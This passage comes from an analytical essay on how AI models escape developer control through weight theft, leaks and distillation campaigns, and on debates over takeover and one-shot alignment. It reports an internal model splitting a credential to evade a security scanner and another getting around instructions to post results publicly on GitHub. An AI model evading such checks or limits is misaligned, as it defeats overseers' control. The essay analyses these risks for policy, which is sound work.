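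The rates of independent routes add up, as Commey shows. Suppose theft contributes 0.04 a year, leaks 0.02 and imitation 0.14. A company that made theft and leaks impossible would still have a 13% chance of losing control within a year, down from 18%. The sum is approximate because one departing employee could take both the weights and the knowledge of how to train a successor.

An escape also matters less once other people have a similar model. If open models take about six months to catch up, most of the added danger comes from an escape during those six months, and the chance of one is about 10% at m = 0.2. Nobody has measured m for a real model, and it probably differs a lot between routes.

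| Route | What leaves | How fast | How complete | Effect of switching the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Weights | Suddenly, perhaps unnoticed | Complete | None on stolen copies; theft stays possible until the developer deletes its own |
| Leak by an approved holder | Weights | About a week for LLaMA | Complete | None on copies already outside |
| Distillation | Answers | Weeks or months | Partial | Ends new collection, but not training on answers already collected |
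| Demonstration and published methods | Ideas | About four months from o1 to R1 | Partial, because the rival must build its own model | None |

### Theft of weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, about protecting model weights. Weights are an attractive target because they contain the results of nearly all the work that went into a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief would also need the model's basic design, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

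*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report it summarizes, lists 38 distinct methods of attack. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and the report sets out five levels of security against them.

Developers do have some advantages in preventing theft. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company may notice or prevent an attempt to copy them. Most employees can do their work through an interface that runs the model without letting them read the whole file. But customers expect a hosted model to be available online at all times, which limits how far the company can isolate it. Hosted access may therefore increase the risk of theft as well as imitation.

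Laboratories made security promises early. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's policy of offering its most capable models to outsiders through an API to keep the weights under control. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks that tie their precautions to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's policy requires stronger security and more testing for a model that crosses a defined capability threshold. OpenAI followed a similar rule when it paused internal work in August 2026.

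These rules usually rely on the developer to measure how dangerous its own model is, so a company that underestimates the danger may both launch the model too readily and guard it too lightly. The company also learns how capable a model is by testing it, when the weights already exist and can be stolen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, which is some evidence about how often such thefts happen. If five companies had each faced a theft rate of 0.2 a year for three years, the chance of no thefts would have been 5%. At a rate of 0.05, it would have been 47%. So a rate as high as 0.2 looks unlikely for thefts that become public, but the record is consistent with both 0.05 and zero. Thefts that left no trace would also be missing from the record, and a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep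 it secret.

A secret theft by one government would put the model in fewer hands than an open-weight release, so the theft might do less harm. But an open-weight release also gives the model to defenders who repair software, and a thief has no reason to share it with them.

Not every break-in makes a step permanent. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview, for example, never had its weights.

### Leaks by people with permission to hold the weights

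Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had the models. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed another leak, which he attributed to an employee of an early-access customer. RAND cites both leaks and concludes that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had "irreversibly leaked".

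Meta's approval process for LLaMA controlled only who received the files first, since a dishonest recipient could give the whole model to everyone. Gated access of the kind Anthropic used for Mythos Preview looks similar, but the developer can still close the account of a user who misuses the answers or shares a password.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of passing on the weights, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 100 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. A developer that needs outside researchers to study its weights could have them work on its own premises or machines, though this would exclude some researchers and make independent work harder.

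Some leakers may mean well. Hendrycks and colleagues list preventing ideological leaks among the open-ended problems of information security, unlike tasks such as patching known flaws. A researcher who leaks a model because they think everyone ought to have it acts much like a developer in the original model of the unilateralist's curse, except that N is now the number of people holding the weights. Even if most of them thought a leak would be harmful, one person who disagreed could still leak the model.

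### Copying a model through its answers

A company can imitate a hosted model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the stronger model many carefully chosen questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks for its own model or grade that model's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the practice is controversial when a company uses false accounts to distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

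In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed distillation campaigns to three Chinese companies, which together had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The largest campaign so far, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, came to light that summer. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives the figures for that campaign.

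| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

The Alibaba campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026, and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put Alibaba's total at 151 million training queries, though queries and exchanges may not be the same unit. By then, Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

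OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 12 memo to a House committee. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and said it had detected new methods of hiding the practice. According to Just Security, the memo described DeepSeek employees getting around OpenAI's access restrictions.

These campaigns can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Banning accounts is also less effective than it would be against an ordinary customer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers with large networks of accounts, and a new account replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

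Kimi K3 may show how a hosted model's abilities can end up in a model that anyone can download. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. If the agencies are right, Moonshot AI announced its imitation when Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks, not counting its shutdown, and permanently released some of Fable 5's abilities less than seven weeks after Fable 5 launched.

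The copy was incomplete, though. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163, but in the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 completed far fewer steps than the best American models. This is possibly because Fable 5's classifiers blocked most hacking requests, which left few hacking answers to copy. A filter on a hosted model may therefore also limit what imitators can learn from it.

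Shutting down a model stops a distiller from asking it more questions, but the distiller keeps the answers it already has. New companies may still be able to start distilling the model, because conversations that other people have had with it could remain on sale. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the purchase of such conversations harder to stop than direct distillation campaigns.

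The American agencies advise companies to subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This risks giving worse answers to honest customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but also flags 1% of everyone else. More than ten honest accounts would receive altered answers for every distiller caught. Developers can improve detection by looking for many accounts that ask similar questions, and by comparing findings with cloud providers and one another, as both Anthropic and the agencies recommend.

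### How much copying explains

Nobody disputes that Chinese laboratories use distillation, but people disagree about how much of their progress depends on American models. Anthropic says a "significant part" does. The agencies call distillation the critical core of the six companies' AI development. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He calls the technique widespread and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

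Each side has something to gain. Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported, and Tian Feng comes from a Chinese AI company. The agencies include GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 seven months after R1, the release that made DeepSeek famous, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

SCSP's chart of the best American and Chinese models also suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", when most of the narrowing had already happened. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering advances and warns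 that such data can't separate them from copying.

A better test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and compare the results. Only the accused companies have what they need to do that. Anthropic can count the questions they asked, but the count is a poor measure of what they gained, since a few thousand well-chosen examples may be more useful than millions of repetitive ones.

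As with an early release of weights, the loss from distillation depends on how much sooner it makes a model's abilities available. If distillation lets a rival publish an equivalent model in six months instead of nine, and harm accrues at a steady rate, the added loss is only about 2.5% of L. The loss is much larger if the rival could never have built the model alone, or if defenders needed those three months.

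### Learning that something is possible

OpenAI offered a preview of o1 in September 2024. The model gave better answers to hard problems by working through a long chain of reasoning first, and OpenAI kept the weights and most of that reasoning hidden. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which worked in a similar way and had a licence that let anyone use and alter it. After that, switching off o1 would not have taken the ability away from anyone who had downloaded R1.

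Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through distillation. This may be partly true, but every rival also learned from o1 that the approach worked, and no account ban could have prevented that.

That knowledge can save a lot of time. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas for improving its models, only one of which works, and needs four months to test each. If it tries them in random order, it will take 22 months on average to find the right one. A competitor's product that reveals which idea works reduces this to four months, even if the competitor doesn't explain how it was done. The laboratory might also never have paid for the search without proof that it could succeed. But DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning before o1 appeared, so the four months between the two models don't show how much time the demonstration saved.

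Detailed knowledge of methods helps rivals even more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a year's worth of these improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

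Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways methods could get out, including casual conversations and conference talks. The experts they consulted thought even attackers with few resources could exploit such human weaknesses. Companies can take the basic precautions now, and most leading developers may already do so. The two highest of the five security levels would restrict researchers' travel and communication, and might require government help.

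Rivals learned from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview that a model could have such strong hacking skills, but the announcement also gave defenders a reason to prepare. Keeping the model secret might have delayed the repairs as well as the imitators.

### An escape that no developer chose

Theft and distillation fit the unilateralist's curse poorly. The developer never judged that losing control of its model would be worthwhile, and the thief or imitator was probably pursuing its own interests rather than honestly misjudging what would benefit everyone. Developers can't prevent a theft by pooling their estimates of how valuable it would be or by deferring to a majority vote.

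But they did decide to build the model and to keep it or offer it to customers. Those decisions created the chance of an escape, so any estimate of their value should subtract the expected harm. Suppose a year of hosted access is worth 5 to the world if the model stays under control, and an escape would do 40 units of harm. With m = 0.2, the expected harm is 7.25, so the year's net value is −2.25. Security that reduced m to 0.05 would cut the expected harm to 1.95 and make the year worth about 3. A developer should therefore decide how much to spend on security together with whether to serve the model, because each decision can change the other.

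If every developer leaves out the harm from an escape, they will all put the value near 5, and averaging their estimates won't correct an error they share. If they include it, they may still disagree about how good their security is, and the most confident will be the most likely to go ahead, which brings back the unilateralist's curse at the earlier decision. Outside security tests would help, because a company's own records don't include the attacks it failed to notice.

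Cancelling a release removes only some of the risk. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it prevented imitators from querying the model, but the company still had weights that someone could steal.

One careful company can't remove the risk for everyone, either. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and each has an escape rate of 0.05 a year, there is a 22% chance that at least one model escapes within a year. The risk grows with the number of developers, as in the original formula, but here it would grow even if they all judged their models perfectly. A thief will probably target the company with the weakest security. That may well be the most optimistic developer, since a company that underrates its model's dangers has less reason to pay to protect it.

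## Which AI decisions fit the one-shot model

Almost any AI model could eventually escape its developer's control, but the developer has to decide what to do with it before knowing whether it will. The one-shot model is a good guide to such a decision if the action being considered passes four tests.

The one-shot model fits an AI decision only if four conditions hold. First, one developer must be able to take the step alone, which isn't the case if a launch needs a government licence. Second, the unrecoverable share must be large enough that even an immediate withdrawal would save little. Third, any harm that a withdrawal could otherwise prevent must occur before the developer can act. Fourth, it must matter little whether other developers repeat the step, because the formula depends only on whether anyone takes it, not on how many do.

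The one-shot model can give misleading results for a step that fails these tests. For the hosted launch with five developers, k = 0.2 and a one-month delay, it gives an expected loss of 0.58, while the true figure is 0.148. It also leaves out repeated launches, which raised the true figure to 0.204.

| Decision | Can one developer do it? | Is the unrecoverable share large? | Does harm come before withdrawal could? | Does repetition change little? | Fit |
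|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Yes, with enough computing power | No, until someone uses or steals the weights | Rarely, since the company can stop the run | No, each run creates more weights to guard | Poor |
| Internal use | Yes | Not at first, but it grows as the model does research | Sometimes, because few people are watching | No, each company can have its own accidents | Poor at first, better after months of research |
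| Gated access | Usually, though governments have intervened | Usually not, with few users | Less often, since the developer knows the users | No, each developer admits different users | Poor |
| Hosted launch | Usually, though governments have intervened | Moderate, and it grows with dependence | Only if the harm is sudden | No, each launch can do new harm | Poor for slow harm, fair for a sudden catastrophe |
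| Open-weight release behind the frontier | Yes, and many can | Yes, but the added harm is small | Yes, since nobody can withdraw it | Yes, and the release mostly repeats earlier ones | Good, but with little at stake |
| Open-weight release at the frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes, since nobody can withdraw it | Yes, for a similar model | Good |
| Publication of a dangerous method | Yes, anyone who knows it | Yes | Yes, since readers can't unlearn it | Yes | Very good |
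| Launch of a system its makers could not switch off | Yes, if that system alone could overpower everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very good, if anyone builds one |

A company can delete a new model's weights the day training ends, before anyone has used them. Training calls for caution mainly because the company could then launch the model or someone could steal its weights.

Of the decisions people have already faced, publishing a dangerous method fits the one-shot model best. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. The case fits the model because one magazine could reveal the secret alone,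 no one could take the information back, and a second article would have added little.

Publishing a method can also make the unilateralist's curse worse for a later step. A gene drive, for example, spreads an altered gene through a wild population, and publishing instructions for making the altered organism is a separate decision from releasing it. If publication raises the number of groups able to release the organism from one to ten, and releasing it has V* = −1, the chance that someone does so rises from 16% to 82%.

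In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. The agreement had no legal force. Such screening probably works less well on AI researchers, who can post their methods online without going through a journal.

### A system that its makers could not switch off

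Nobody has yet built the system in the last row of the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that its makers would get only one attempt to control it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect the makers of superhuman AI to lose control of it by default.

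One argument divides AI development into two periods. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. After that point it could do both, so it must never try. Researchers can survive a failed test only in the earlier period, but their methods have to work in the later one, when the AI can do something no weaker AI could.

An online supplement to the book compares testing an AI before it can take over to choosing a dictator. The supplement is reproduced under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a critical post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak. In the comparison, someone might first put a colleague called Bob in charge of a town to see if he abuses his power, but the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of how he would behave with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI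 into thinking it has a real chance to take over, but they would need a reliable theory of how it thinks to know whether the trick had worked.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, says the question is whether researchers can learn enough from weaker AI. Critics often take the one-shot argument to mean that nobody can learn anything useful from it, a reading he rejects. His example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe. NASA had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth could fully reproduce.

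Yudkowsky also argues that a gradual failure can still be final. In 1940, German forces entered France one division after another, but France could not extend its border fortifications, the Maginot Line, in the time between one division and the next. One commenter objects that the line was meant to channel any attack through the Low Countries, but doesn't think this defeats the argument. Another restates the argument in terms of whether a system goes off course faster than people can correct it. This resembles the earlier formula h/(h + d), in which a withdrawal comes too late if the catastrophe happens before the developer can act.

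OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to human-level AI, and it held back GPT-2 partly for that reason. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this approach iterative deployment. Releasing systems gradually also gives society time to adapt.

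Barak makes a similar argument in more detail. He argues that AI systems improve gradually and become superhuman at different skills at different times, and that defenders and safety researchers can use the improved systems too. He therefore expects a series of worsening accidents long before any AI could kill everyone. If people ignore those accidents, the result could still be terrible, but in his view humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". He also points out that the book describes failed reactors and spacecraft but not the many that worked.

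### Whether small failures resemble the fatal one

The two sides agree on more than they sometimes admit. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems teach researchers something, and OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates the claim that one attempt will be critical from the claim that people can't learn enough beforehand. For example, people landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they could practise in similar enough conditions. The two sides disagree about whether failures in weaker AI systems resemble the failures that would matter most.

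Repeated tests on weaker systems can greatly reduce the estimated risk that a method for controlling AI will fail on a system able to overpower its makers. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk starts at 50%. A method that would work on the powerful system passes every test on weaker ones, while a method that would fail has a 70% chance of passing with each new generation. After ten generations without a failure, the risk drops to 3%.

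Now suppose that a fifth of unsound methods fail only when the AI really could win, so they pass every earlier test. After the same ten generations, the chance that the method is unsound is still 18%. Further tests can never bring it below about 17%, because they can't reveal that kind of failure.

This also makes the unilateralist's curse hard to correct by sharing evidence. After ten good generations, a developer that thinks hidden failures are impossible would put the risk at 3%, while one that thinks 60% of unsound methods would fail this way would put it at 38%. They could share every test result and still disagree, and the more optimistic one would decide whether to launch.

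Barak thinks hidden failures are unlikely because they require an unusual combination of motives. An AI would have to care about taking over, identify with later AIs, and wait several generations for one of them to act. He expects any tendency to deceive to appear gradually, early enough for people to notice it. A commenter on his post replies that people might not notice it if AIs learn to hide their intentions reliably long before they can take over, because researchers could then study only the AIs that are too weak to hide their intentions.

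The failures that companies have reported so far were mostly visible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to use a login credential that a security scanner kept blocking. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. It wrote openly, to its user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI paused the model, built tests from the failures it had seen, improved its monitoring and restored limited access.

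That incident supports Barak's view of current systems. OpenAI's tests had missed the behaviour, but the company could find and correct it because the deployment was limited and monitored. The incident provides much less evidence about a system that could overpower its makers, and such a system might have good reason not to explain itself. No amount of experience with weaker systems can settle the question completely, although a better understanding of how AI systems reason could help.

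When evidence about a model's safety is incomplete, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the company's approach favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that OpenAI should have to prove the assumptions behind its plan for superintelligence. The standard Brundage describes might be acceptable for a hosted model that the company can withdraw within hours. But if nobody could switch a system off, its developer should have to show that it is safe before launch, because people couldn't reverse the launch if it revealed a danger.

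In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms shifted. But OpenAI would probably have to judge for itself when that had happened, and an over-optimistic company would tend to notice too late.

Carlsmith suggests trying to avoid the critical attempt altogether. Better defences and a wider spread of power could keep any single AI system from becoming able to overpower everyone else. This would change the last row of the table, because one developer's launch would no longer be enough to cause the catastrophe. These measures might not prevent several AI systems from taking over together, especially if people relied on some of them to restrain the others.

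The size of the danger also depends on factors that the one-shot model can't estimate. Lawfare's review of the book calls its main thesis unproven because the thesis depends on how hard AI is to align with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before the first superhuman system. An irreversible launch can still turn out well. The one-shot model gives the chance that someone launches when they shouldn't, but it needs an estimate of the launch's harm as an input.

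### Retractable steps that add up

Several steps that a developer could withdraw one by one can add up to a change that nobody can reverse. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can easily change it but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

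Suppose several companies each launch one AI service, and customers connect every service to every other. Withdrawing a service prevents 0.1 units of harm but causes 0.02 units for each connection it breaks.

| Services | Cost of withdrawing one | Harm prevented | Cost of withdrawing all | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

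With four services, any company can sensibly withdraw its own. With eight, no company has a good reason to withdraw alone, although everyone would be better off if all eight services ended together. With twelve, even a joint withdrawal would do more harm than good. Each launch was reversible when the company made it, and no company ever had to decide whether to take a permanent step.

Competition makes a company less likely to withdraw a service, because its customers can move to a rival. Public demand can also make a reversal unlikely, which is why Armstrong worries about popular products, such as one that automates an entire profession.

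Knowledge can build up in the same way, even after a company withdraws the original work. In 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to its internal Slack, but the model got around its restrictions and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another organisation was testing on the contest. This method was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread just as fast.

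People who disagree about a single critical attempt can still agree about this danger. In the discussion under his post, Barak accepts that AI systems could cause human extinction if they became deeply integrated into infrastructure and all acted maliciously at once. Carlsmith also describes how AI systems could gradually disempower people without working together, if enough of them escaped control and seized resources separately. People would have time to recover between escapes if they came months apart, but might not if they came days apart.

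The one-shot model describes this kind of permanence poorly, because no single developer causes it. If one of the twelve companies had raised its action threshold and stayed out, the other eleven services would still have been too expensive to withdraw separately. Someone needs to review the launches together before dependence becomes too great. After the incident with the login credential, OpenAI began monitoring whole sequences of its model's actions, because a series of actions could each look acceptable and still produce an unacceptable result. Regulators could review product launches in a similar way, for instance by checking each year whether hospitals and banks could still manage without the products.

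### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

An important objection to the principle of conformity is that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, writing that if they "backtest" their principle against history, it is not clear that following it would have made the world better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War showing that the American position was hopeless. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

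Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. One is that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Another is that a wider vote, including people without access to the papers, might have supported Ellsberg. This second reply could undermine their principle, because anyone who can choose the voters after seeing the result can use the principle to justify almost anything.

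Their strongest reply is that other pressures used to hold people back. Scholars in earlier centuries may have deferred so much to authority that the unilateralist's curse usefully offset their deference. Science now rewards people for being first, which may have weakened that restraint. AI companies can also earn money and attract researchers by launching first. Governments sometimes hold them back, as with the Fable 5 order, but such orders have little effect once someone has published the weights.

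In many of the favourable cases, other people could also correct a mistake. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, against the medical opinion of the time. If he had been wrong, the doctors could have stopped. In Armstrong's example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because the later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their products, but the market usually stops them before they do much damage.

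Armstrong contrasts these with lead in petrol, whose designer should have taken more care because governments in the 1920s had no effective way to detect and control pollution. Austin's rabbits are a similar case. These examples suggest that acting alone does the most good where someone else can catch mistakes.

Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers doesn't fit this pattern, because it couldn't be undone and many people still think he was right. A defender of acting alone can also argue that waiting for agreement can do permanent harm, since soldiers and civilians were dying while the papers stayed secret. The fact that errors could be corrected therefore explains much of the favourable record, but not all of it.

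The best counterargument is that a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that 99 in 100 permanent steps gain 1 each and the other loses 200. Each step then loses about 1 on average. A society that took 100 such steps would still have a 37% chance of seeing no disaster, and in that case acting alone would look like an excellent policy. If people could limit the loss to 2, each step would gain almost 1 on average, and acting alone really would be excellent.

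People could study the introduction of rabbits and leaded petrol afterwards, but nobody would be left to record a mistake that killed everyone. Historical cases can therefore support acting alone where people can survive and correct their mistakes, but they provide little reassurance about a permanent step with a small chance of an extreme loss.

### Deferring more when less can be undone

If the argument for acting alone depends largely on people being able to correct mistakes, developers should defer to others more as the share of harm that can't be undone rises. The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much more. Suppose again that four developers face a mix of good and bad steps, for which the best common action threshold is 1 if every step is permanent. Now suppose they can withdraw harmful steps, so that only part of the harm remains, while the gains from good steps stay the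 same.

| Harm that remains after withdrawal | Best threshold for a lone developer | Best common threshold for four developers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half | −0.39 | 0.77 |
| A quarter | −0.78 | 0.55 |

A lone developer can reasonably try a step that it expects to be slightly harmful, because it keeps the whole gain if the step turns out well and avoids most of the loss if it doesn't. Its thresholds therefore fall below zero. With four developers, the threshold stays above zero because the one that goes ahead has probably overestimated the step's value.

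The best common threshold falls as more harm becomes recoverable, but less than proportionally. When withdrawal removes three quarters of the harm, the threshold falls by less than half. A developer that multiplied its threshold by the remaining share of harm would use 0.25, which is too low. The table also supports the earlier finding that an off switch can make the unilateralist's curse worse, because the gap between the lone and common thresholds grows from 1 to 1.33.

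Suppose one of four developers values offering its new model at +0.7, the highest estimate of the four. It first considers a hosted launch, where withdrawal would leave about a quarter of any harm, roughly the share given by k = 0.2 and a one-month delay. Its estimate is above 0.55, so it can launch without the others' agreement, though it should share what it learns. If the launch is harmful, with V* = −1, the chance that at least one of the four would go ahead is 22%. Because withdrawal removes most of the harm, the expected loss is about 0.06. If all four had used the threshold for a lone developer, the expected loss would have been 0.22.

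The same developer then considers publishing the weights, when no rival is likely to publish an equivalent soon. The threshold is now 1 and the developer's estimate is still +0.7, so it should hold back. It could still publish if the others examined its evidence and agreed that the release would do good. If the release is harmful, with V* = −1, raising the shared threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.09.

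The developer also has to decide whose opinions count. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to take an action leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the action harmful. A vote among companies that have built a dangerous model would exclude those that decided not to build it, and so could make informed opinion look more favourable than it is. For a hosted launch, advice from a few other developers may be enough. For a frontier weight release, the developer should also consult people who could be harmed and experts with no commercial interest in the release.

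### Developers that call every step retractable

A developer can get around this rule by calling a permanent step retractable. If all four developers did this and used a threshold of 0.55 instead of 1, the chance of the V* = −1 step would rise from 9% to 22%, and they could not undo any of the harm. The opposite mistake is usually less serious. If they treated a mildly good retractable step (V* = +0.5) as permanent, they would take it 77% of the time instead of 93%.

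Even honest developers can get this wrong. Yudkowsky describes how NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander so that they could correct its software from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive any more updates, including one to fix this mistake.

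An over-optimistic AI developer is likely to misjudge both a model's value and its own ability to withdraw the model. It is therefore safer to treat a step as permanent until the developer has shown that it can be reversed. Before a hosted launch, the developer could show outsiders a list of everyone who holds the weights and carry out a timed shutdown. It should also test its monitoring, because noticing a problem has often taken longer than switching a model off. Outside testers could misuse the model without warning the security team and measure how long the team takes to find them.

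These tests would cost money and delay some useful launches, and small developers might find them hard to afford. The amount of testing should depend on how much harm the model could do, so a spelling checker would not need a shutdown drill. The developer of a more dangerous model would need to repeat the tests after launch, as more people come to depend on it.
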